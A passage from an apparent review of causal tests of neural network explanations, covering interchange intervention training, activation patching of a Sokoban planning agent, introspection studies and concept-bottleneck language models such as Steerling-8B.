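| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network answers "true" if the sum is greater than 1, so it is right every time. Suppose the first unit is meant to represent the first input and the second unit the second input. An experimenter runs the network on "false, true" but replaces the first unit's value with 0.45, the value it has for "true, false". Both inputs now count as true under the causal model, so the answer should be "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network answers "false".

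There are 32 such swaps, 16 for each unit, and the network matched the causal model on 26 of them, or 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a swap it had got wrong. After that it matched on all 32, and its outputs for ordinary inputs did not change. Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the penalty falls to zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly predicts the effect of every swap.

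A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should name. The test set contained combinations that were missing from training.

| Training | Correct answers | Agreement under swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Ordinary plus decoders | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Ordinary plus swapped input images | 90.90% | 92.00% |
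| Interchange interventions | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange interventions plus decoders | 96.01% | 96.64% |

Training the decoders alongside the network adjusted its weights, but this alone made no difference to its answers or its structure. Training with whole images swapped in the input worked almost as well as training with internal values swapped. But in a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, networks trained on altered inputs answered perfectly yet had very low agreement under internal swaps. Good behavior across many altered inputs therefore didn't guarantee that a network had the intended structure.

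Geiger and colleagues also trained an agent to follow commands to walk to an object of a given size, color and shape on a grid. The causal model identifies the object, computes its horizontal and vertical distance, and derives the moves. For new combinations involving size, agreement between the network and the causal model when internal values were swapped was 35.57% with ordinary training, 65.18% with interchange interventions, and 75.34% with decoders as well. For targets in a direction not seen in training, agreement was at most 11.79%, so the parts of the network assigned to the causal model's variables were a poor guide to the agent's behavior there.

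The results also depend on which units the variables are assigned to. In the digit task, assigning the variables to later layers of the network did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results.

### Does training create the link it measures?

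Both methods train a network to respond to interventions and then measure how well it responds. One objection is that a high score shows how this network works, but not how it would have worked without the special training.

Comparison with ordinary training shows how far the objection applies. In the duck experiment, the re-routed decoder had the same connection from report to memory but no special training, and it scored close to chance, so nearly all of the causal link came from the training. In the digit task, an ordinary network already agreed with the causal model on 88.80% of swaps between training images. Much of the structure was therefore present without the special training, although it did not extend to the new combinations.

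Retraining an agent with causal self-talk would produce a different agent, whose reports might give reasons that the original never had. As with readable surrogates, this matters little when deciding whether to deploy the retrained agent, but a great deal when investigating an accident that the original caused. Roy and colleagues suggest adding the method to an existing agent by fine-tuning it and limiting which weights change. That should keep the new agent closer to the original, but even if the two behaved identically, they might not decide in the same way, as the taxi networks of Gross and colleagues suggest.

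### Models trained to describe themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoided the objection by keeping the target language model fixed and training a copy of it to answer questions about the target. They obtained many of the correct answers by intervening on the target. In one task, they ran it on "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. In another, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often different explainers predicted the whole outcome correctly for the target Qwen3-8B.

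| Explainer | Internal state replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B (a different model) | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made most of the difference, but the copy also had an advantage over the other model, which Li and colleagues attribute to the copy's privileged access to its own internals. These explanations are based on real interventions, unlike descriptions that merely sound plausible. But the target model never receives them, so in this respect the explainer is a decoder that writes sentences. Li and colleagues also mention the reverse, training a model to behave in line with its explanations, even where those explanations were inaccurate. They advise checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

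Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, train a model to explain its own answers more faithfully. They insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The model gets a reward if its explanation mentions the inserted word when the word changed the answer, or leaves it out when it did not. On a scale where 0 means no correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, scores rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training. Models trained on random words improved little or not at all when the insertion was a phrase suggesting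 the user's opinion.

These models answer before they explain, so here too the explanation has no effect on the answer. Cheah and colleagues therefore call the property they train for "explanatory faithfulness", to distinguish it from causal faithfulness.

Several studies from 2026 change a model's internal state and check its report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires what it calls grounding, meaning that changing the internal state must change the report. The test with the ducks worked in the opposite direction, since the experimenters changed the report and watched the action. An ordinary decoder can easily pass the grounding test. If someone changes the battery number in a robot's memory, a good decoder will report the new number, even if the robot never uses it to choose a route.

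Grounding is still worth testing, because a model can give an accurate report without drawing on its internal state, for instance by guessing from the text how active one of its neurons is likely to be. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their own neuron activations and attention weights, and found that intervening on these during training made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers absent from training. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) similarly adds an artificial signal to a model's internal state while the model reads one of ten sentences, and trains the model to say which sentence it was.

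The objection about training applies to these reports as well. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected "pain" state that changed its behavior. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The trained model's perfect score showed that it could learn to report the state, but not that it would have done so without training.

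## Interventions inside agents that were not built to be transparent

Training an agent to report on itself also changes the agent. Researchers can avoid this by editing an ordinary trained agent's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. These edits can test what causes the agent's decisions even though it was not designed to be explained, so they are the strongest counterexample to the claim that causal tests require built-in transparency.

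### How to edit a network while it runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a part of the network that seems to represent a concept. It may be a component, such as a layer, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes spread over many units.
2. Predict how the agent would act if the concept had a different value.
3. Run the agent, change that part of its internal state, and let everything else run as usual.
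4. Compare the action with the prediction, and with the effect of an edit that should make no difference.

Suppose a robot's memory contains the numbers (2, 5, 1) and the direction for "locked" is (1, 0, −1). Adding the direction changes the memory to (3, 5, 0). If the robot now takes a detour, the combination of numbers apparently affects its route, even though no single number stands for the lock.

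Activation patching replaces an activation, the output of some part of a network for a given input, with the activation from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes sentences about landmarks. An analyst runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap to train networks.

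A patch tests one component, while causal abstraction tests a whole explanation, written as an algorithm with named variables. For each variable V, the analyst chooses a part H of the network and a map τ that translates the state of H into a value of V. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always agree:

output of the algorithm under do(V = τ(h)) = output of the network under do(H = h)

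In practice, researchers usually try a sample of swaps and count how often the outputs match. The algorithm that matched Geiger and colleagues' small network on 26 of 32 swaps met this definition of a causal abstraction only after the network was trained further.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether an agent without a planning module had learned to plan in this game. The agent played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its network, an existing design called DRC, had three layers, each of which stored 32 numbers for every square and updated them three times before each action.

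The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. After 250 million training steps, it solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, as one might expect of a planner. But a complicated set of habits might produce the same pattern.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. They recorded 3,000 games and trained linear decoders to predict these facts from the agent's 32 numbers for a single square. Each decoder has only 160 weights, so it can hardly compute a plan by itself. In 1,000 new games, these decoders did far better than decoders given the board instead of the agent's memory.

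When the decoded answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the first route was impossible, and a longer, workable one replaced it after a few updates. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately, but this evidence, like the rest, was still observational.

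To test whether the agent used the plans, they edited its memory of particular squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and wₖ is the decoder's list of weights for answer k, such as "never" or "left". The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

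As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. Each number below is an average over five decoders or five sets of random vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, decoder | Agent's path, random | Box's path, decoder | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

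The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, and their results varied widely. In the third layer the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five sets worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Some disturbances on the short route probably make the agent avoid it, whatever they represent. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and added only the direction, the success rate fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's path. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where the decoder's vectors succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

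The decoded plans changed along with the behavior. Part of the change in the plans is automatic, because adding wₖ to a square raises the decoder's score for answer k there by ‖wₖ‖², even if the agent ignores the edit. But the researchers edited only the start of the long route, and in their examples the decoded plans followed the rest of it too.

A further experiment tested whether editing the agent's plan could improve its play. In 200 levels, a box stood at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent tended to push it onto the nearest target, which blocked the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved most of them if it could wait before moving. Some edits let it solve such levels without waiting. Edits to the agent's path worked well in the second layer, where edits to the box's path did no better than random ones. In the third layer,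 edits to the box's path worked much better.

Roy and colleagues' argument about decoders still holds, but the weights of these decoders identified variables inside the agent that affect its actions. Bush and colleagues could change those variables without any retraining, and in this way they causally tested an internal reason in an agent without built-in transparency.

Signs of planning were unusually easy to look for in the Sokoban agent because its memory had the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent with a different type of network and in one that played a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

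They also tracked the agent during training, and found that the decoded concepts became clearer as the agent began to benefit from waiting. In other cases, internal changes may not show in behavior. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, study an agent in a grid world by measuring susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance. They extend the method to regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best possible, and report that the agent develops internally in ways not visible in its policy. The study concerns how the agent develops and does not test why it makes a particular decision.

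### The case for explaining agents as they are

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying interpretability tools to the trained network, without changing its design or copying it into a simpler model. Their main argument is that many agents already exist, and rebuilding them to be transparent is often not feasible. They also think that built-in designs scale poorly to groups of agents, often reduce performance, and can miss behavior that emerges only when agents interact.

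Poupart and colleagues propose research on editing a trained agent to remove a dangerous habit without retraining it, intervening on the messages between agents to learn what they mean, and steering the members of a swarm towards cooperation. SCoBots are a partial exception to the argument about performance, although they were tested in single-agent games. Poupart and colleagues accept that post-hoc tools have problems too, including explanations that create an illusion of understanding.

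### An edit that creates its own effect

Makelov and colleagues describe an illusion that can arise when an analyst patches only one direction within a component. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and b be the component's activations on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

A hypothetical robot shows how this can mislead. The robot stores the state of a lock in t, which is 1 for locked and −1 for unlocked. The component under study contains two other numbers, d, which copies t but does not affect the action, and e, which is always 0 in normal runs. The robot takes a detour if t + 2e is greater than 0.

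The analyst patches from a run with a locked door into a run with an unlocked one, using a direction that weights d and e equally, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The patch adds (1, 1) to the component, changing (d, e) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The table compares this patch with others.

| Run | d | e | t | t + 2e | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | detour |
| Door unlocked | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | direct |
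| Unlocked, patched along v | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | detour |
| Unlocked, d and e both patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | direct |
| Unlocked, t patched | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | detour |

The patch along v makes the robot take a detour, as though the door were locked, by activating e, which Makelov and colleagues would call a dormant pathway. In normal runs, v varies only because of d, which has no effect, so v plays no part in the robot's ordinary detours. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the patch that the robot uses v to remember the lock. Patching the whole component would have exposed the mistake.

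Makelov and colleagues found a real case of misleading patching in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right person's name. They searched automatically for directions that change the model's answer and found one in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching a direction is not always misleading, since they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role. The vectors in the Sokoban study came from decoders trained on undisturbed games, not from a search for edits that change behavior, which makes a dormant pathway less likely but does not exclude one.

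### States the network would never produce

In the robot example, the patched pair (0, 1) never occurs in a normal run. Edits often put networks into such states, where training has not determined how they respond. Blurring a patch of a game screen causes the same problem. Bush and colleagues found that their edits were less successful when they multiplied wₖ by a large factor, probably because this pushed the agent's memory outside its usual range.

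Copying a whole component's state from a real run keeps that state realistic, but it may still be combined with states in the rest of the network that never accompany it in a real run. Changing a concept in one place may also have no effect if the network stores it in a second place or a backup component takes over. The analyst may then wrongly conclude that the concept played no part.

The Sokoban experiment was partly protected against misleading edits because the agent had to finish the puzzle by a particular route, which a badly disrupted agent would rarely manage. Built-in variables, such as the paddle distances in a SCoBot, can also take impossible values, but a person can read the SCoBot's tree to see what it will do in that case and why.

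### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is true but not both, and another checks for "true, false" and "false, true" separately.

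They first tested every possible circuit in this network, meaning every subset of its units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logical operations that fit their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started from two algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

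As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The biggest counts come from the weaker tests, which checked only whether a circuit gave the right answers and whether the labels fitted its activations. The 159 matches are more troubling for causal analysis because all of them passed the intervention test. Some of them place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which Méloux and colleagues also count as a conflict. They acknowledge that networks this small may differ from large models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears with size.

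The result of an individual intervention holds no matter how many algorithms fit. For example, setting part of a robot's memory to a new value could make it take a detour. But the value might mean "the door is locked" or "this corridor is slow", and the two may have had the same effect in every test so far. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic reply, which other researchers also made to Makelov and colleagues, that an explanation can be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This may satisfy an engineer who wants to steer a robot, but not someone investigating an accident.

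Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that matches can be too easy to find because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map τ can be. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any network to any algorithm. For example, if a robot's memory is slightly different in every situation, a map that works like a giant lookup table could assign each memory whatever value the algorithm needs, so the match would be due to the table.

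Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, and Bush and colleagues used linear decoders. But that restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how a network encodes information.

### Finding a concept without being able to correct a mistake

An accurate decoder may also give people little control. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65 (45%) of the hazards. Yet a linear decoder of its internal state scored a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 98.2%).

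They then tried to correct the 79 hazards that Qwen had missed without losing the 65 it had recognized. One method used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that may correspond to concepts. Two others, applied at different layers, shifted the model's state along the average difference between its states for recognized and missed hazards. They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model with a bottleneck layer of 33,732 named medical concepts.

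| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Recognized hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20 hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, strongest shift at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, strongest shift at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

At an ordinary strength, the two shifts corrected no more errors than they introduced. At half the maximum strength, the shift at layer 23 produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a shift in a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The layer 23 shift therefore probably had some effect specific to its direction, but even the strongest shift left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

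Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge, as measured by a decoder, and its answers. The two figures measure different things, and the real gap may be smaller. A better method of classifying the model's answers raised its detection rate from 45% to 73%. The way the cases were collected may also have inflated the decoder's score. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A decoder that detected only the source of a text would have an AUROC of about 83%.

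Steerling was no easier to correct, although concepts were built into its design. Of the fixed settings tried for the hazard concepts, zero worked best, which makes little sense if the model uses those concepts to recognize hazards. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the model's concept values were below 0.01, and they suspect that most of the information bypasses the concepts. Even in a model built to be transparent, then, finding a concept may not be enough to correct a mistake.

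### Checking an explanation found afterwards

The simplest way to check whether an edit's effect is specific is to compare it with a control edit. The control should be about as large as the real edit, because a weak one would make almost any real edit look specific. In Sokoban, tests with random vectors showed that disturbance alone explains some of the successes, but few of those for boxes in the third layer. In Steerling, comparison with random concepts showed no detectable effect specific to the hazard concepts. Patching a whole component can reveal a dormant pathway.

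Another check is whether the explanation predicts results that nobody used to form it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call success at this "fruitfulness" and distinguish it from accuracy on the data the explanation was made to fit. The Sokoban edits are a good example, because Bush and colleagues trained their decoders on ordinary games and then used them to change the agent's behavior in specially designed levels.

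Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favor explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated it is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. A researcher could rescue a failed explanation of the Sokoban agent by adding an exception for each level where an edit failed, but every exception would increase k. The same penalty would count against a map that works like a lookup table. It does not fully answer Sutter and colleagues, who see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity once nonlinear maps are allowed.

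Comparing rival explanations can make a test much more informative. One explanation of the Sokoban edits is that the vectors change the agent's plan, and another is that any disturbance puts it off the short route. Suppose an edit would succeed in a new level with probability 0.8 if the first explanation were true and 0.3 if the second were. Eight successes in ten independent levels would then multiply the odds in favor of the first by (0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)², or about 209. However, the researchers made each set of 200 Sokoban levels by reflecting and rotating 25 designs, so those levels would provide less evidence than 200 independent ones.

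*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. This partly avoids the problem that researchers can compare only the explanations they have thought of. The method makes variants of a network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then checks whether the variants' internal states are more similar to the original network's than to the other network's.

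They tried the method on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, but their internal similarity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An analyst can use a result like this to see that an explanation of one network may not apply to another that behaves the same way, but not to identify an unknown algorithm.

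### What a built-in design adds

To test an ordinary network, an analyst has to find the relevant variable, choose a map from its states to a concept, and show that an edit works through that concept. Built-in transparency fixes the variable and the map in advance, so the analyst cannot adjust the map until it fits. This removes the difficulty raised by Sutter and colleagues. The analyst still has to check for leakage and for edits that do no better than random ones, as in Steerling. Built-in transparency therefore reduces the checking needed to test whether a given variable affects a decision, but such tests were already possible without it.

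A SCoBot differs in kind from the Sokoban agent because it computes its action only from a known list of variables. Anyone who reads the program can confirm that nothing else affects the choice, even if a neural network selects the action. No number of successful edits could establish this for the Sokoban agent, since some untested part of its memory might also matter. However, reading the SCoBot's program does not show whether each variable contains only what its name describes. Checking that requires experiments on both kinds of agent.

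## Language models built with readable internal variables

The designers of SCoBots could list the objects in a game of Pong before training began. Many of today's agents run on language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. Some of that text consists of commands, such as an instruction to pay a refund. Nobody can list everything such a model will need to represent, but several groups have built named variables into language models.

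The most extensive attempt is probably Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It is the model in which Basu and colleagues had little success correcting missed medical hazards, although only about 8% of its named concepts are medical.

### Where the names come from

A concept bottleneck needs training data labeled with concepts, and no suitable set of labels existed for the range of text that a language model reads. Madsen and colleagues generated one:

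1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing".
3. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to passages, and used it to label 11 billion passages of training text.

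To check the concept names, the researchers showed people lists of words typical of passages with a given concept. Across 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the generated names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones. But some lists had no clear subject. In an earlier phase with 100 concepts, 17% of responses described the words as incoherent.

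This study tested the labels but not the variables the model learned from them. To test the variables, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept makes most likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### A sum for every token

Steerling's main network turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a long list of numbers. An ordinary language model would compute its next token directly from h. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

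h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts. The model gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The part u is a similar sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

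where W(y) is the list of output weights for that token.

Several parts of the training encourage the model to use its concepts. The training penalty increases when the model's activations disagree with the labels or when the unnamed part duplicates the named one. Training also sometimes drops ε, and at least half the time it replaces the predicted concepts with the labeled ones.

### Nativeness, agreement and validity

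Madsen and colleagues define an "inherently interpretable" model by five conditions. Three of them concern causes:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δℓ is the observed change in a logit and Δ̂ℓ the predicted one, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
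- Validity: the intervention is of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

The other two concern meaning. Interpretation requires each name to describe its variable accurately, which leakage can prevent. Coverage requires the explained part to account for a set minimum share of the output.

An example with invented numbers shows how to check agreement. A delivery robot runs on a model like Steerling and is about to write either "detour" or "direct". The named concept "locked doors" has an activation of 0.8, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the logit of "detour".

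| Source of the logit | "detour" | "direct" |
|---|---|---|
| "Locked doors" | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Other named concepts | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Remainder ε | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.4 |

An experimenter lowers the activation from 0.8 to 0.2. The predicted change in the logit of "detour" is (0.2 − 0.8) × 1.5 = −0.9. When the experimenter reruns the final layer, the logit falls from 3.0 to 2.1, which matches the prediction exactly, so the model passes with any tolerance. The word "direct" is now more likely than "detour".

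The result depends on holding ε at its old value. Since ε is defined as what the concepts leave over, a program that recalculated it after the edit would raise its contribution from 0.3 to 1.2, and the logit of "detour" would return to 3.0. For the same reason, the three parts add up to the original hidden state in an unedited run, so splitting h does not change the output. The named concepts are therefore native in a weaker sense than the variables of a SCoBot, whose action selector receives only those variables.

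As with reward decomposition, exact agreement at the final layer follows from the arithmetic. An opaque network computes the activation of "locked doors", so this agreement does not show that the activation depends on locked doors. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their definition as a guarantee for particular questions, not a claim about every neuron.

Editing an earlier layer is a harder test of the explanation. Suppose such an edit lowers the activation of "locked doors" to 0.2 but also disturbs other concepts, so that the logit of "detour" falls by 1.3. The explanation still predicts a fall of 0.9, and the difference of 0.4 would exceed a tolerance of 0.1.

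Madsen and colleagues used edits of this kind to steer a late version of the model from its main training run. They added a concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers. A language model then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, both on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The table gives averages for 72 concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
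| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.072 | 0.972 |

Adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more than asking the model for it, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such edits in training, so the intervention was not valid by their own definition. They later added a training phase for steering.

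These conditions can also be applied to networks not designed to be readable. The memory that Bush and colleagues edited in their Sokoban agent was native to its decisions, and in most levels the agent changed its route as they had predicted. Validity is more doubtful, because the agent was not trained on edited memories. Madsen and colleagues say that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training does not guarantee it. Their claim is more defensible than the claim that only built-in transparency allows a causal test.

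### How much passes through the named concepts

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the three contributions to a logit and calculate the share that comes from concepts:

(|k·W(y)| + |u·W(y)|) / (|k·W(y)| + |u·W(y)| + |ε·W(y)|)

Steerling's average is 0.876, but this figure counts the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. For example, if the named concepts contributed 0.2, the unnamed concepts 6.8 and the remainder 1.0, the score would be 0.875, although the named concepts supplied only 2.5% of the total. A high score therefore does not rule out the suspicion of Basu and colleagues that most of the information bypasses the named concepts.

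Their own evidence for this is also inconclusive. They found that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01, but that leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts above it. Most values should also be near zero anyway when a passage is about one subject. Their failed edits are better evidence, although they may have tested an earlier version of the model.

Removing ε would raise the score to 1 by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this in smaller models but kept ε because the models without it were noticeably less capable.

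### What the concepts cost

The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter main network but only 4% of Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows. To find out whether the module also makes learning less efficient, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as the model grows.

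The evidence for this is encouraging, but it is indirect at full size. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The fitted curves are very uncertain. The smallest models with concepts also did unusually badly because the concepts took up most of their parameters, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to label the training text.

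Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or 21 days on 320 A100 chips. After further training, it came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed in their data and design, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the concepts.

Steerling was weak at some skills that agents need. At the end of the main training run, it solved about 5% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of code in the training text, not to the concepts, and they later added more code.

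### Concept bottleneck language models

Steerling was trained from scratch. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a layer of named concepts to an existing language model and trains the two together. One version classifies text and another generates it.

The classifier scores a restaurant review on 248 concepts, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes", and a linear layer uses only these scores to reach a verdict of positive or negative. It was 98.1% accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary model. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", the classifier's verdict on 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices.

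This is a causal test of a stated reason, and the concept clearly affected the verdicts. However, its name is somewhat misleading, because the researchers set every concept associated with negative reviews to zero in the training labels for positive reviews. If a customer loved the food but found it expensive, the review would be labelled as not mentioning the price. The variable therefore represents something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", so switching it off also removes some information about the verdict itself. Setting these labels to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%.

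Writing text requires far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so the second version has a layer of unnamed variables beside the layer of named concepts. Sun and colleagues noticed that the model might then rely on the unnamed variables and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier fail.

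They tested the result by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, letting the model write 100 tokens, and checking whether the text matched the chosen concept.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Success with this training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76% | 21% |

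The models without this training had the same connection from concepts to words but used it much less often, like the agents that Roy and colleagues gave a re-routed decoder. A setting of 100 may also be far outside the concepts' normal range. If so, the test shows that the concepts can control the text but is weaker evidence of how much they affect it when the model writes normally.

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named variables. Two indicate whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. Setting the reply variables worked 91% of the time. That test did not change the variable for a harmful request, so it does not show whether detecting harm causes the chatbot to refuse a request.

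Named concepts have also worked in models with a narrower purpose. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to generate proteins. Setting a concept changed the intended property of the protein three times as much as the comparison methods did, and the models' general performance was similar to that of ordinary protein models.

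### Weight-sparse transformers

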